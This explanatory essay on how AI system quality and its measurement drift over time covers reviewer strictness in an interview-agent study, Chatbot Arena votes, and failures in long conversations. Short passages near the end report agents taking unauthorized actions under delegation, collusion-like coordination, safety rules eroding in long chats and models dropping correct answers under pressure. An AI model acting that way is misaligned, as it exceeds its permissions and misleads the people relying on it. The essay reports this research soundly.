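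A and B scored different interviews within each batch, so the comparison assumes that neither got harder ones. It also assumes that the gap between their scores stayed the same. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more than chance would explain, though with no trend. The best check is to use only A's scores, which need no correction. They rose by 0.124 a month, or about 0.55 over the same period. This check would miss a change in standards that both reviewers shared, and people's standards for AI can rise over time.

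The reviewers' strictness also depended on what they were judging. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's on pauses but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging 2.0% of interviews while A flagged 5.0%. The reviewers mostly agreed about whether something had happened, such as the video freezing, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A single adjustment for strictness would therefore be wrong for many areas.

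Zhang and Esposito advise giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on all the batches. They treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer, so a company that replaces its judge should first have the old and new versions score some of the same batches.

### What got better

Most of the clear improvement was in the structure of the conversation, where the share of interviews with a problem fell from 63% to 23%. Pauses, sound quality and the match between sound and picture probably improved too, but the evidence for each is weaker after adjusting for the number of areas tested. Four areas didn't change, although three of them were close to perfect from the start.

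The agent became smoother, but by August it was about as likely to fail badly as it had been five months earlier. The corrected rate of critical failures was 2.8% in late March, peaked at 6.3% in early May and was back to 2.5% by 10 August. The peak came after a large release on 12 April, which coincided with a rise of 0.20 in the overall score. The agent may not have caused all of the failures at the peak, because nearly three-quarters of critical failures involved sound and picture being out of step, and a defect in the recording system may have caused some of those.

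The applicants changed as well. The share of interviews for software and engineering jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. Nobody knows whether the later applicants were easier to interview. The change in applicants seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the areas that improved were mostly the ones engineers had worked on.

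Support tickets are a second check because they don't depend on the reviewers or the checklist. From 5 May to 17 September, the ratio of interview complaints to tickets about technical problems fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio of interview complaints to the estimated number of interviews fell by about 7% a month. The number of complaints did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. These declines agree with the reviewers' scores and would be hard to explain by a change in the reviewers' severity.

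The agreement is weaker over the months in which both records exist. Up to the end of August, complaints per interview fell by only 3.8% a month, which could easily be chance. Many applicants also don't complain about a bad interview, and applicants may have become more or less likely to complain as fewer of them came through referrals.

### How fast a result goes out of date

Suppose the company stops testing after the last batch. Its best guess about the agent stays the same, but the guess becomes less certain each week. If the weekly movements are independent, their variances add up, so after h weeks the variance of the estimate is

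P + qh

P is the variance just after the last test, and q is the variance of one week's movement. Apart from changes at logged releases, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the level typically moves by 0.086 in a week, which makes q about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. After five weeks the standard deviation is

√(0.003 + 5 × 0.0074) = 0.20

The uncertainty in the estimate grows from 0.13 after two weeks to 0.30 after twelve. When it reaches 0.20, there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent is more than 0.20 better or worse than the estimate. The largest change at any release, in April, was also 0.20, so the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened. Reviewers took about a week to score half of a typical batch and several weeks to score the last few interviews, so results were already partly out of date when the company received them.

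The five-week figure is rough. Fourteen batches are too few to estimate precisely how much the level moves, and plausible values of q give answers from 1 to 21 weeks.

In this model, uncertainty grows without limit. Uncertainty about the agent that switched between a sound and an impaired condition levelled off because the agent kept returning to those two conditions. A checklist score has a minimum and a maximum, so the formula suits weeks better than years.

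### Steady drift or a few steps

The formula treats the agent's movement as gradual, but most of it came in a few steps. Zhang and Esposito tested this by estimating the weekly movement again after allowing the level to jump freely at certain times:

| Jumps allowed | Typical weekly movement | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 |
| At the three releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 |
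| At the releases and in late May | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.151 |

Allowing for the releases made almost no difference, so the company's list of releases would have been a poor guide to when its agent changed. The largest jump came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April release. No drift is detectable once the model allows for that jump, so the estimate of five weeks depends heavily on one unexplained change.

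This doesn't show that the agent was otherwise stable. The plausible range in the last row still extends to 0.151, well above the original estimate. Removing the largest change from any short, noisy series also tends to make the rest look stable.

The step might have come from an unlogged change to settings, an unannounced update by the model's supplier, or a different mix of applicants. The reviewers may also have contributed a little. In the 1 June batch, B scored only 0.53 below A, but the correction assumes the usual 0.79. Since B scored about half of that batch, the correction makes the batch look about 0.13 better than A's scores alone would. For the previous batch, the difference was 0.06.

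If changes come in steps, the age of a test result matters less than whether something has changed since. A result could stay accurate for two months and then become wrong overnight. It therefore makes sense to test after every release and log every change to settings and suppliers. Regular tests are still necessary because the log can miss a change, as it did in May.

### How often to test

The right interval between tests balances the cost of testing against the cost of relying on an old result. Let c be the cost of one batch, and let k turn errors into money, so that relying on a wrong estimate costs k times the square of the error each week. If the company tests every h weeks, testing costs c/h per week. The variance grows steadily from P to P + qh between tests, so it averages P + qh/2. The total weekly cost is

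c/h + k(P + qh/2)

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where its rate of change with h is zero:

−c/h² + kq/2 = 0, so h = √(2c / (kq))

This assumes that each batch is large enough to bring the uncertainty back down to about the same P, however long the company has waited.

Zhang and Esposito don't calculate an interval, because they don't know c or k. As an invented example, suppose that a batch costs $3,700 and k is $62,500, so that being wrong by 0.20 costs $2,500 a week. With q at 0.0074, as in the study,

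h = √(2 × 3,700 / (62,500 × 0.0074)) = √16 = 4 weeks

The company would then spend $925 a week on testing, and the uncertainty that builds up between tests would cost it another $925. Testing every two weeks or every eight would raise that total by 25%. The best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a batch, so a batch four times as expensive would only double the interval.

The plausible range for weekly movement gives intervals from just under two weeks to more than eight. A company that settled on four weeks would pay at most about 29% more than the lowest possible total at either end of the range, so a rough estimate of q is good enough for setting a schedule. k is harder to estimate, because few companies know what it costs them to be wrong about an agent.

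### Testing is only useful if someone can act on it

If no decision depends on the results, a wrong estimate causes no extra loss, so k is zero. The formula then gives an infinite interval, which means the company shouldn't test at all. Zhang and Esposito give an example in which an agent has two suspected faults. Only one does any harm, which costs 10, and repairing either costs 1. A perfect test would reveal which fault is harmful.

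| Repairs the company can make | Expected gain without the test | Gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Without the test, a company that can make only one repair has to guess which of two possible faults to fix, and it guesses right half the time. If it can make two repairs, it can fix both, so the test only saves it an unnecessary repair. Testing is most valuable when a company can make some repairs but not enough to cover every possible fault.

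The interview company received new results about every fortnight but released changes only three times in five months. This suggests that fixing problems, rather than finding them, was slowing it down, although a policy of bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern. Critical failures rose after the April release and peaked in early May, but the next logged release was in mid-July.

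A company can also act on a result by stopping a bad release. In May and June, reviewers' overall impression of a version still in development fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, and the problem never reached the public version. The checklist scores for the same recordings barely changed, so a company that relied on the checklist alone would have missed the problem. This is a good reason to ask reviewers for an overall judgement as well.

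No record shows that the scores led engineers to fix or stop anything. No entry in the change log mentions a reviewer's finding. Engineers also made changes no more often than chance would predict in the week after reviewers finished half of a batch, though this statistical test was too weak to rule out a connection. The company tested the agent throughout, so there is no untested period or product to compare it with. The agent improved during the testing, but it might have improved as much without it. To find out, a company would have to record which finding prompted each change and deliberately vary how much it tests over time.

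Zhang and Esposito instead ask what share of the improvement testing must have caused to pay for itself. Reviewers' pay totaled $7,806 a month. September had about 428 fewer complaints than it would have had at May's ratio of complaints to technical tickets. Assuming each complaint costs the company $100, testing breaks even if it caused 18% of that reduction. This calculation favors testing, because the average reduction from June through September was much smaller and the cost excludes the engineers' time.

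Zhang and Esposito have ties to micro1, which appears to be the company in the study. Esposito is its chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's *Professor Mark Esposito*. The company sells human evaluation and monitoring of AI agents, according to micro1's *The visibility and improvement layer for enterprise AI*. In *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (Kaur, 2026), its sales director offers customers protection against "reviewer drift".

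Both researchers also worked with micro1's founder on an economic model, published before the interview study as *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that an AI system's capability loses value as tasks and standards change, and concludes that companies will always need people to evaluate and maintain the system. It estimates that this work could occupy 5% to 7% of all labor in the long run. The conclusion that people will always be needed follows largely from the assumption, since the model gives a share of labor above zero whenever capability loses any value.

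A company that sells testing stands to gain from a finding that test results expire within weeks. But the study also reports that drift disappears once the late-May step is removed, and that the benefit of testing is unproven. The commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the five-week figure than about the correction for reviewers, which is easy to check against A's scores alone. The five-week figure depends on more choices and would benefit from an independent analysis.

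### When the people checking an agent are overloaded

A company that can't repair an agent immediately can have people do more of the agent's work in the meantime. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this choice for services such as fraud detection. An AI system gives each task a risk score, then either decides the task itself or passes it to a human reviewer. The system's reliability switches at random between a normal condition and one or more degraded conditions, in which a mistake at the same risk score costs more.

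Each task that goes to a person delays the others in the queue. Wang and Rachev show that the cheapest policy is to pass on a task when

expected cost of an AI mistake ≥ cost of a review + cost of the added delay

When the queue is longer, passing on a task adds more delay, so the AI system should keep riskier tasks for itself. When the system's reliability falls, its mistakes do more harm, which is a reason to pass on more tasks. But a company that expects the low reliability to last may also want to save its reviewers for the worst cases, which is a reason to pass on fewer. Wang and Rachev's proof that the system should pass on more tasks depends on assuming that the added harm from mistakes outweighs the benefit of saving reviewers.

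There is also a limit to what reviewers can absorb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they can handle 6 tasks a minute, and that safety requires them to see 4 a minute in normal conditions and 9 when the AI system is degraded. If it is degraded 20% of the time, the average workload is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 tasks a minute

The reviewers can keep up in the long run, though the queue will grow by 3 a minute during each bad spell. If the system is degraded half the time, the average is 6.5, and the queue will keep growing whatever the threshold unless the company accepts unsafe decisions, turns tasks away or hires more people.

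Wang and Rachev also simulated a service that receives 10 tasks a minute. The best fixed threshold reportedly cost 58.37, a policy based only on the queue cost 27.00, and one based on both the queue and the system's condition cost 26.05. Adding the system's condition saved little money in this simulation, but it cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

However, the figures don't fit the model's stated settings. Five reviewers who each handle 1.2 tasks a minute can handle 6 in total, but the paper gives 7.5. At 6 a minute, a fixed threshold that sends the riskiest 40% of tasks to people should cost about 24 a minute: 8 for reviews, 2 for delay and 14 for mistakes. That is less than the cost reported for the supposedly optimal policy, so the simulation is poor evidence of how much a company would save. The argument about the limits of human capacity doesn't depend on the simulation.

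The interviewer's few large steps fit switching between conditions better than steady drift, although 14 batches are far too few to estimate how often such an agent switches. But Wang and Rachev assume that the company always knows which condition its system is in. In their simulation a degraded spell lasts five minutes on average, whereas a typical interview in the other study waited about a week for its score. A company would need a much faster signal to use such a policy, and a false alarm would send extra work to people who may already be behind. Wang and Rachev also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue, though they acknowledge that tired reviewers could become slower or less accurate as work piles up. In that case, sending them more tasks would add errors as well as delay.

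## Unchanged chatbots that were judged more harshly over time

An agent's scores sometimes fall even though the agent hasn't changed. The interview study could not have detected a change in standards that both reviewers shared. To detect one, researchers need something that doesn't change while people keep judging it for many months.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. The votes were on pairs of unchanged models, and the researchers concluded that voters had become harder to please.

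### Four possible votes

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, whose names stay hidden until after the vote. The visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one marking scheme.

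Voters make a relative judgement when they pick the better of the two answers on the screen, but an absolute one when they choose "Both are bad", because they are then comparing the answers with their own standard. AI Engineer (2026), in its summary of a talk about the site, gives the example of asking for a joke. One joke may be less bad than the other even though neither is worth using.

Chen and colleagues describe the standard as a threshold, r. If the voter sees the two answers as having quality a and b, the vote is "both are bad" when

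max(a, b) < r

A voter rejects both answers if both fall below the voter's threshold, and otherwise picks the better one or calls a tie. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5.5 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 6.5, the same voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better.

A higher threshold can also change the ranking, depending on which votes it affects. Suppose that out of 100 votes the stronger model wins 40 and the weaker model 20, so the stronger one has 67% of the votes that pick a winner. Voters then become stricter, and 15 of those 60 votes turn into "both are bad". If ten of the 15 were wins for the stronger model and five for the weaker, the stronger model's share is still 67%. If all 15 were wins for the weaker model, the stronger model's share rises to 89%. Whether the ranking stays the same therefore has to be checked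 in the data.

### Harsher votes on the same models

The frozen models were dated snapshots and models with published weights. Chen and colleagues excluded model names that could refer to a changing model, and compared votes on each pair of models only with other votes on the same pair. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

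Few pairs lasted that long. Half the votes were on pairs that people judged for about two months or less, and 92% of the votes came in 2024, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while ties stayed about as common as before. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with an uncertainty of about two points either way over the full seven and a half months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in that time. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9.4 points, but that year had few votes, and most were on a small set of early models.

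The steady ranking in 2024 is evidence against two other explanations. Careless voting would have moved the stronger model's share toward one half, and deterioration in only the stronger model of each pair would have lowered its share. But harder questions could make both models fail more often without changing which one people prefer, so a steady ranking doesn't show that the voters changed.

Chatbots across the whole site improved a great deal over the 15 months, but voters also became harsher, so the share of "both are bad" votes did not reflect the improvement. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes on all models was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

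### Prompts, voters, the website and the servers

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to test other explanations:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Same network address over at least a month | 1.90 |
| First vote from each address, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
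| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |

All of these are larger than chance would readily explain. They differ in how well they rule out the alternative.

The most serious alternative explanation is that prompts became harder. The site's operators used a language model to label every prompt for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these labels, along with language, code and mathematics, lowers the trend only to 1.63. But the recorded features explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so they may miss much of what makes a question hard. Nobody can check this, because the public records don't include the text of the prompts. Chen and colleagues calculate how much the missing features could matter if they had changed along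 with the recorded ones. If all features together explained 10% of the variation, the trend would fall to 0.98, and it would disappear only if they explained 23%. Harder prompts could therefore account for a good part of the rise, but probably not all of it. The prompts that people sent most often would make a better test. Votes on them show a rise of 1.61, but there are too few to rule out no rise.

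A change in who votes is less likely to be the whole explanation, because returning voters and newcomers both became harsher. But the evidence on returning voters is weaker than it sounds, because the records identify voters by network address, which a household or a university may share. A returning voter may also have moved on to harder questions. When Chen and colleagues compared votes cast more than a month apart from the same address on the same pair, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers can't have learned to be strict by voting on the site, but those who arrived in 2024 may have differed from those who arrived in 2023.

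The voting page changed 56 times. Chen and colleagues compared votes only within the periods between changes, so that a sudden effect of a new design could not count toward the trend. The rise is 1.03 points a month when all 56 changes are used to divide the periods, and 2.61 when only the 11 largest are used. Both figures are above zero, but they differ enough that the size of the rise is uncertain.

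A gradual rise in standards also wouldn't produce the sudden jumps in the data. "Both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when traffic on the site surged. Together these jumps nearly equal the whole estimated rise in 2024, although smaller drops at other dates partly offset them. The August jump doesn't create the overall trend, which is still 1.56 without the last week of data. But an influx of different visitors, or a change on the site, is a more natural explanation for a jump within days than a change in what people expect from AI.

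The remaining possibility is that companies changed how they served the frozen models, for example by adding instructions or a new length limit. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether the length of each model's answers stayed stable, and only 8 of the 40 models passed. Chance could explain some of the other 32 failures, but not most of them. For example, answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month, and those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2% a month.

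The changes in length may come from the prompts instead of the servers. The calculation adjusted for the opposing model, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English, but not for what people were asking. If people began to request essays instead of facts, a frozen model's answers would get longer. Whether the prompts or the servers changed, something other than the voters' standards was changing. Pairs of models whose answers stayed stable in length still show a rise of 1.16 points a month. This is the best evidence that changes in how the models were served don't explain everything, though a model can get worse without writing more or less.

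Some increase survives every check, so voters probably did become stricter. How much stricter is much less certain than the figure of 1.71 suggests.

### Why people might become harder to please

A voter can become stricter by expecting more, or by noticing more faults in the same answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023) reports that when users complained in July 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, OpenAI's Peter Welinder suggested that people who use a model heavily start to see problems they had missed. The Arena votes partly fit this, since within the same month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". Users can also notice a real loss of quality, as they did with Claude in 2025 and 2026.

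Chen and colleagues think that people judge a model against all the AI they have used, so each better model makes the older ones look worse. But voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model. The researchers infer that standards rise slowly, though the result would be the same if seeing better models had no effect. The models on the site improved at an almost constant rate over the period, so the data can't separate their influence from that of anything else that grew steadily.

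Research on computer-generated speech shows more directly that absolute scores depend on what else people hear. Listeners rate recordings from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from 2013 alongside modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally.

In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took recordings from a test of 187 systems and played only the better ones to new listeners. In the original test, nobody had given the lowest score to any of the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, many gave the lowest score, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. Part of that fall may be due to luck, because a system that gets into the top group through a lucky first score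 will tend to score lower the second time. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

These listeners heard the better systems in the same session, so the experiments show a quick effect of context. The Arena study tested for such an effect and did not find one. The experiments support the idea that a score of 4 can mean different things in different tests, but they are not evidence that standards rise over months.

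Relative judgements can change too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that models' scores changed after a redesign of its site that let people continue with a new pair of models after voting. The winning answer from one round became part of the context for the next, and some models did better when that context came from their own family. It also reports that users' preferences had shifted.

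### Correcting scores with frozen models

A platform can measure a change in its judges by continuing to show them models that don't change. The correction is

corrected change = change for the model − change for the frozen pairs in the same months

Suppose voters reject a chatbot's answers 15% of the time in January and 24% in June, while rejections of the frozen reference pairs rise from 16% to 23.5%. Subtracting the reference pairs' 7.5-point rise from the chatbot's 9-point rise leaves a corrected rise of 1.5 points, so most of the chatbot's apparent decline was not caused by changes in the chatbot.

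Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the shared movement from frozen pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that from the votes on its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the models seemed to be getting worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a clear upward trend, and one had a clear downward trend.

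The correction works even if no one knows why the votes changed. If prompts become harder for every model, subtracting the change common to all models removes that effect too. This helps a company check whether its own model has deteriorated, but it also means that the method's success is not evidence that standards rose.

The correction fails if the references change together. For example, if the site began to cut every answer short, all the models would get worse at once and the correction would hide the decline. Each reference also has to overlap in time with the models it is used to correct. A platform that retires all its old models at once loses the link between old and new ratings, as the interview company would have if its only long-serving reviewer had left.

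Harsher judging also has to affect the reference models as much as the model being checked. On Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of open-weight models and by 1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. If the operator used the open-weight pairs to correct the results for the other pairs, an unchanged OpenAI model would appear to improve by about 0.7 points every month.

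The same change in the threshold can raise rejection rates by different amounts. If answer quality follows a bell curve, a shift that raises rejections of a weak pair from 25% to 35% would raise those of a strong pair from 5% to only 9%. Subtracting the weak pair's ten-point increase from the strong pair's 9% would give an impossible negative rate. References should therefore be about as good as the model in question. This problem was small in the Arena data, where rejections rose at similar rates for the weakest and strongest thirds of pairs.

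Health surveys use a related method called anchoring vignettes, in which people rate fixed descriptions of imaginary patients. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* treats a change in the average rating of identical vignettes as a sign that people's standards have shifted. To use vignettes to correct people's ratings of their own health, researchers must assume that everyone understands a vignette in the same way and judges the imaginary patient by the standard they apply to themselves. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight countries and found that they failed in comparisons between countries. Blind voting makes it safer to assume that Arena voters judge old and new models by the same standard, unless they can recognize an old model by its style.

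A stricter method is to show voters the same saved prompts and answers a year later, which keeps the questions and servers fixed as well as the models. To test whether better models raise people's standards, Chen and colleagues also propose an experiment in which some people use a stronger AI system and others a weaker one before they all rate the same saved answers.

A corrected score doesn't measure how satisfied people are now. If they reject more answers because they now use chatbots for more demanding work, an unchanged model really is serving them less well. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw figures next to the corrected ones.

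## AI agents during long conversations and tasks

The models in the Arena study had fixed weights, but their condition could still change during a conversation because a language model produces each output from both its weights and its context. During a long run (one conversation or task from start to finish), the context fills with earlier instructions, the model's own answers, results from software tools and sometimes messages from other agents. Any of these can change how likely the next step is to succeed. A tired doctor needs several nights of sleep to recover, but restarting a model with an empty context restores its original condition at once.

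### Instructions spread over several turns

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. To test how this affects language models, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and some melt. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only when the boy will be ready for his snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn.

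Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on database tasks, for example, fell from 97% to 44%. Splitting the instructions removed little information, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message.

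Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times, which let them compare a model's good runs with its bad ones. The score in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could usually still do the tasks, but much less dependably. They tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then build on it even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their longer answers left more room for wrong assumptions.

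This problem is smaller in newer models, but it remains. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and scored performance from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. The study didn't include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

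Other recent results are mixed. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may simply be harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models use evidence from earlier in a conversation and found that GPT-5 was nearly stable and several open-weight models were much less stable. Letting a model look up documents doesn't solve the problem, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), partly because the search finds different documents when a question is asked in pieces.

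In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%, so much of the loss is not inherent in language models.

### The model's own earlier answers

Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 of their conversations to see how much a model's earlier answers harm its final one. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier answer with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577.

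The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks marked right or wrong, blanking the earlier answers turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 5.6 percentage points. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because running the same conversation twice can give different answers. But in 40 conversations with the model Qwen3-14B, blanking raised the score by 0.36 more than rerunning the last step did. Blanking helped most when the task was to call software functions. It usually did harm when the task was to write code, perhaps because the earlier answers contained useful work.

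Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked one answer at a time. On average, blanking an answer improved the result 31.5% of the time, made it worse 10.8% of the time and otherwise changed nothing. The harmful answers weren't consistently near the end, so a simple rule such as deleting the most recent ones wouldn't work.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Suppose a model's accuracy per step stays the same throughout a task. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to one half after about 693 steps, so a small improvement in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible.

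Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that accuracy per step changes during a task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

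A model's accuracy could decline over a long task because the context gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the total it started from was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

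Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them. These models became less accurate after several mistakes, whereas a person who noticed them might become more careful.

Reasoning removed the effect on this task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers within a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while the best models without written reasoning managed no more than six. Newer models have therefore largely overcome this weakness on simple, repetitive work. It may return if an operator turns reasoning off to save money. Reasoning also did not stop o3 or DeepSeek-R1 from doing worse when instructions came in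 pieces.

### Acting on outdated facts

A long context can also contain facts that were true earlier in the task but no longer are. For example, a research team might decide how many outside assistants to hire based on the number of items to label, then change that number. The agent needs to notice that the hiring decision is also out of date.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 234 conversations of this kind about research, shopping and personal finance, and ended each with questions whose answers depended on the latest facts. Models that had the full conversation in context answered only 15% to 28% of the questions correctly. About 64% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers were the specific wrong answers that outdated or misleading information would lead to. The shorter conversations contained only about 3,000 tokens, so they did not fill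 the models' context windows.

These figures greatly overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues designed the conversations to mislead a careless reader. They also tested mostly small models with reasoning off. On an existing memory test in which the model had all the necessary evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. An AI judge attributed 16 of those failures, about 5% of all questions, to outdated or incomplete use of the facts. Human reviewers tended to attribute fewer failures to this cause.

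Even a low error rate matters if people act on the answers. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an old procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. The result is wrong even though each part of the system seems to have worked.

### Influence from other agents

When several agents work together, each agent's messages enter the others' contexts, so one agent can change how the others behave. Pan and colleagues cite research showing that interaction can make agents conform to one another or coordinate in ways that resemble collusion.

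They also describe experiments in which work was passed down a hierarchy of agents. In some hierarchies, unauthorized actions became more common as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when the agents completed more of the work.

An agent's clean record when working alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. Adding agents to check the work may also help less than expected, because agents built on the same model often failed together in experiments that Pan and colleagues cite.

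### Constant, rising and falling hazard

The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. It can stay constant during a run, rise or fall. Suppose three agents each work for three hours, with these chances of failing in each hour:

| Hazard | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Chance of finishing without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 10% | 10% | 73% |
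| Rising | 5% | 10% | 15% | 73% |
| Falling | 15% | 10% | 5% | 73% |

The three agents have the same success rate on three-hour tasks, but someone who checks on them after two hours and finds no failures should trust them to different degrees. The chance of getting through the last hour is then 90% for the first agent, 85% for the second and 95% for the third.

Outdated facts and errors that cause more errors both tend to make the hazard rise. Similarly, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI gave no failure rates, so its statement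 doesn't show how quickly the risk grew.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, measured how the risk that a model will abandon a correct answer changes during a conversation. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly and challenged each answer up to eight times. Some challenges appealed to experts or majority opinion, and others were emotional or rude. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails, let them include conversations in which the model never gave way. They found that the risk wasn't constant and described it as accelerating under continued pressure. An abrupt change in meaning from one message to the next raised the risk sharply.

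The paper also reports that a large total change in meaning over a conversation protected the models from failing. This may be circular, because a conversation has to last to accumulate much change. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the conversations with the most accumulated change failed soonest.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested their model as a warning system on 140 recorded conversations. In 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, it gave a warning before the first wrong answer, typically two turns ahead. It also gave a warning in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. Overall, about 87% of the conversations with a warning went on to fail. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where fewer people argue with correct answers. For example, if one conversation in ten failed and the warning rates stayed the same, about 31% of the conversations with a warning would fail.

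### The half-life model

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the agent runs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

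Half the time is not good enough for most work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete more reliably. If the hazard is constant for each hour of human work, success declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of H hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

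0.5^(t/H)

so the length of task an agent completes with probability p is

t = H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a half-life of 27 hours, this gives

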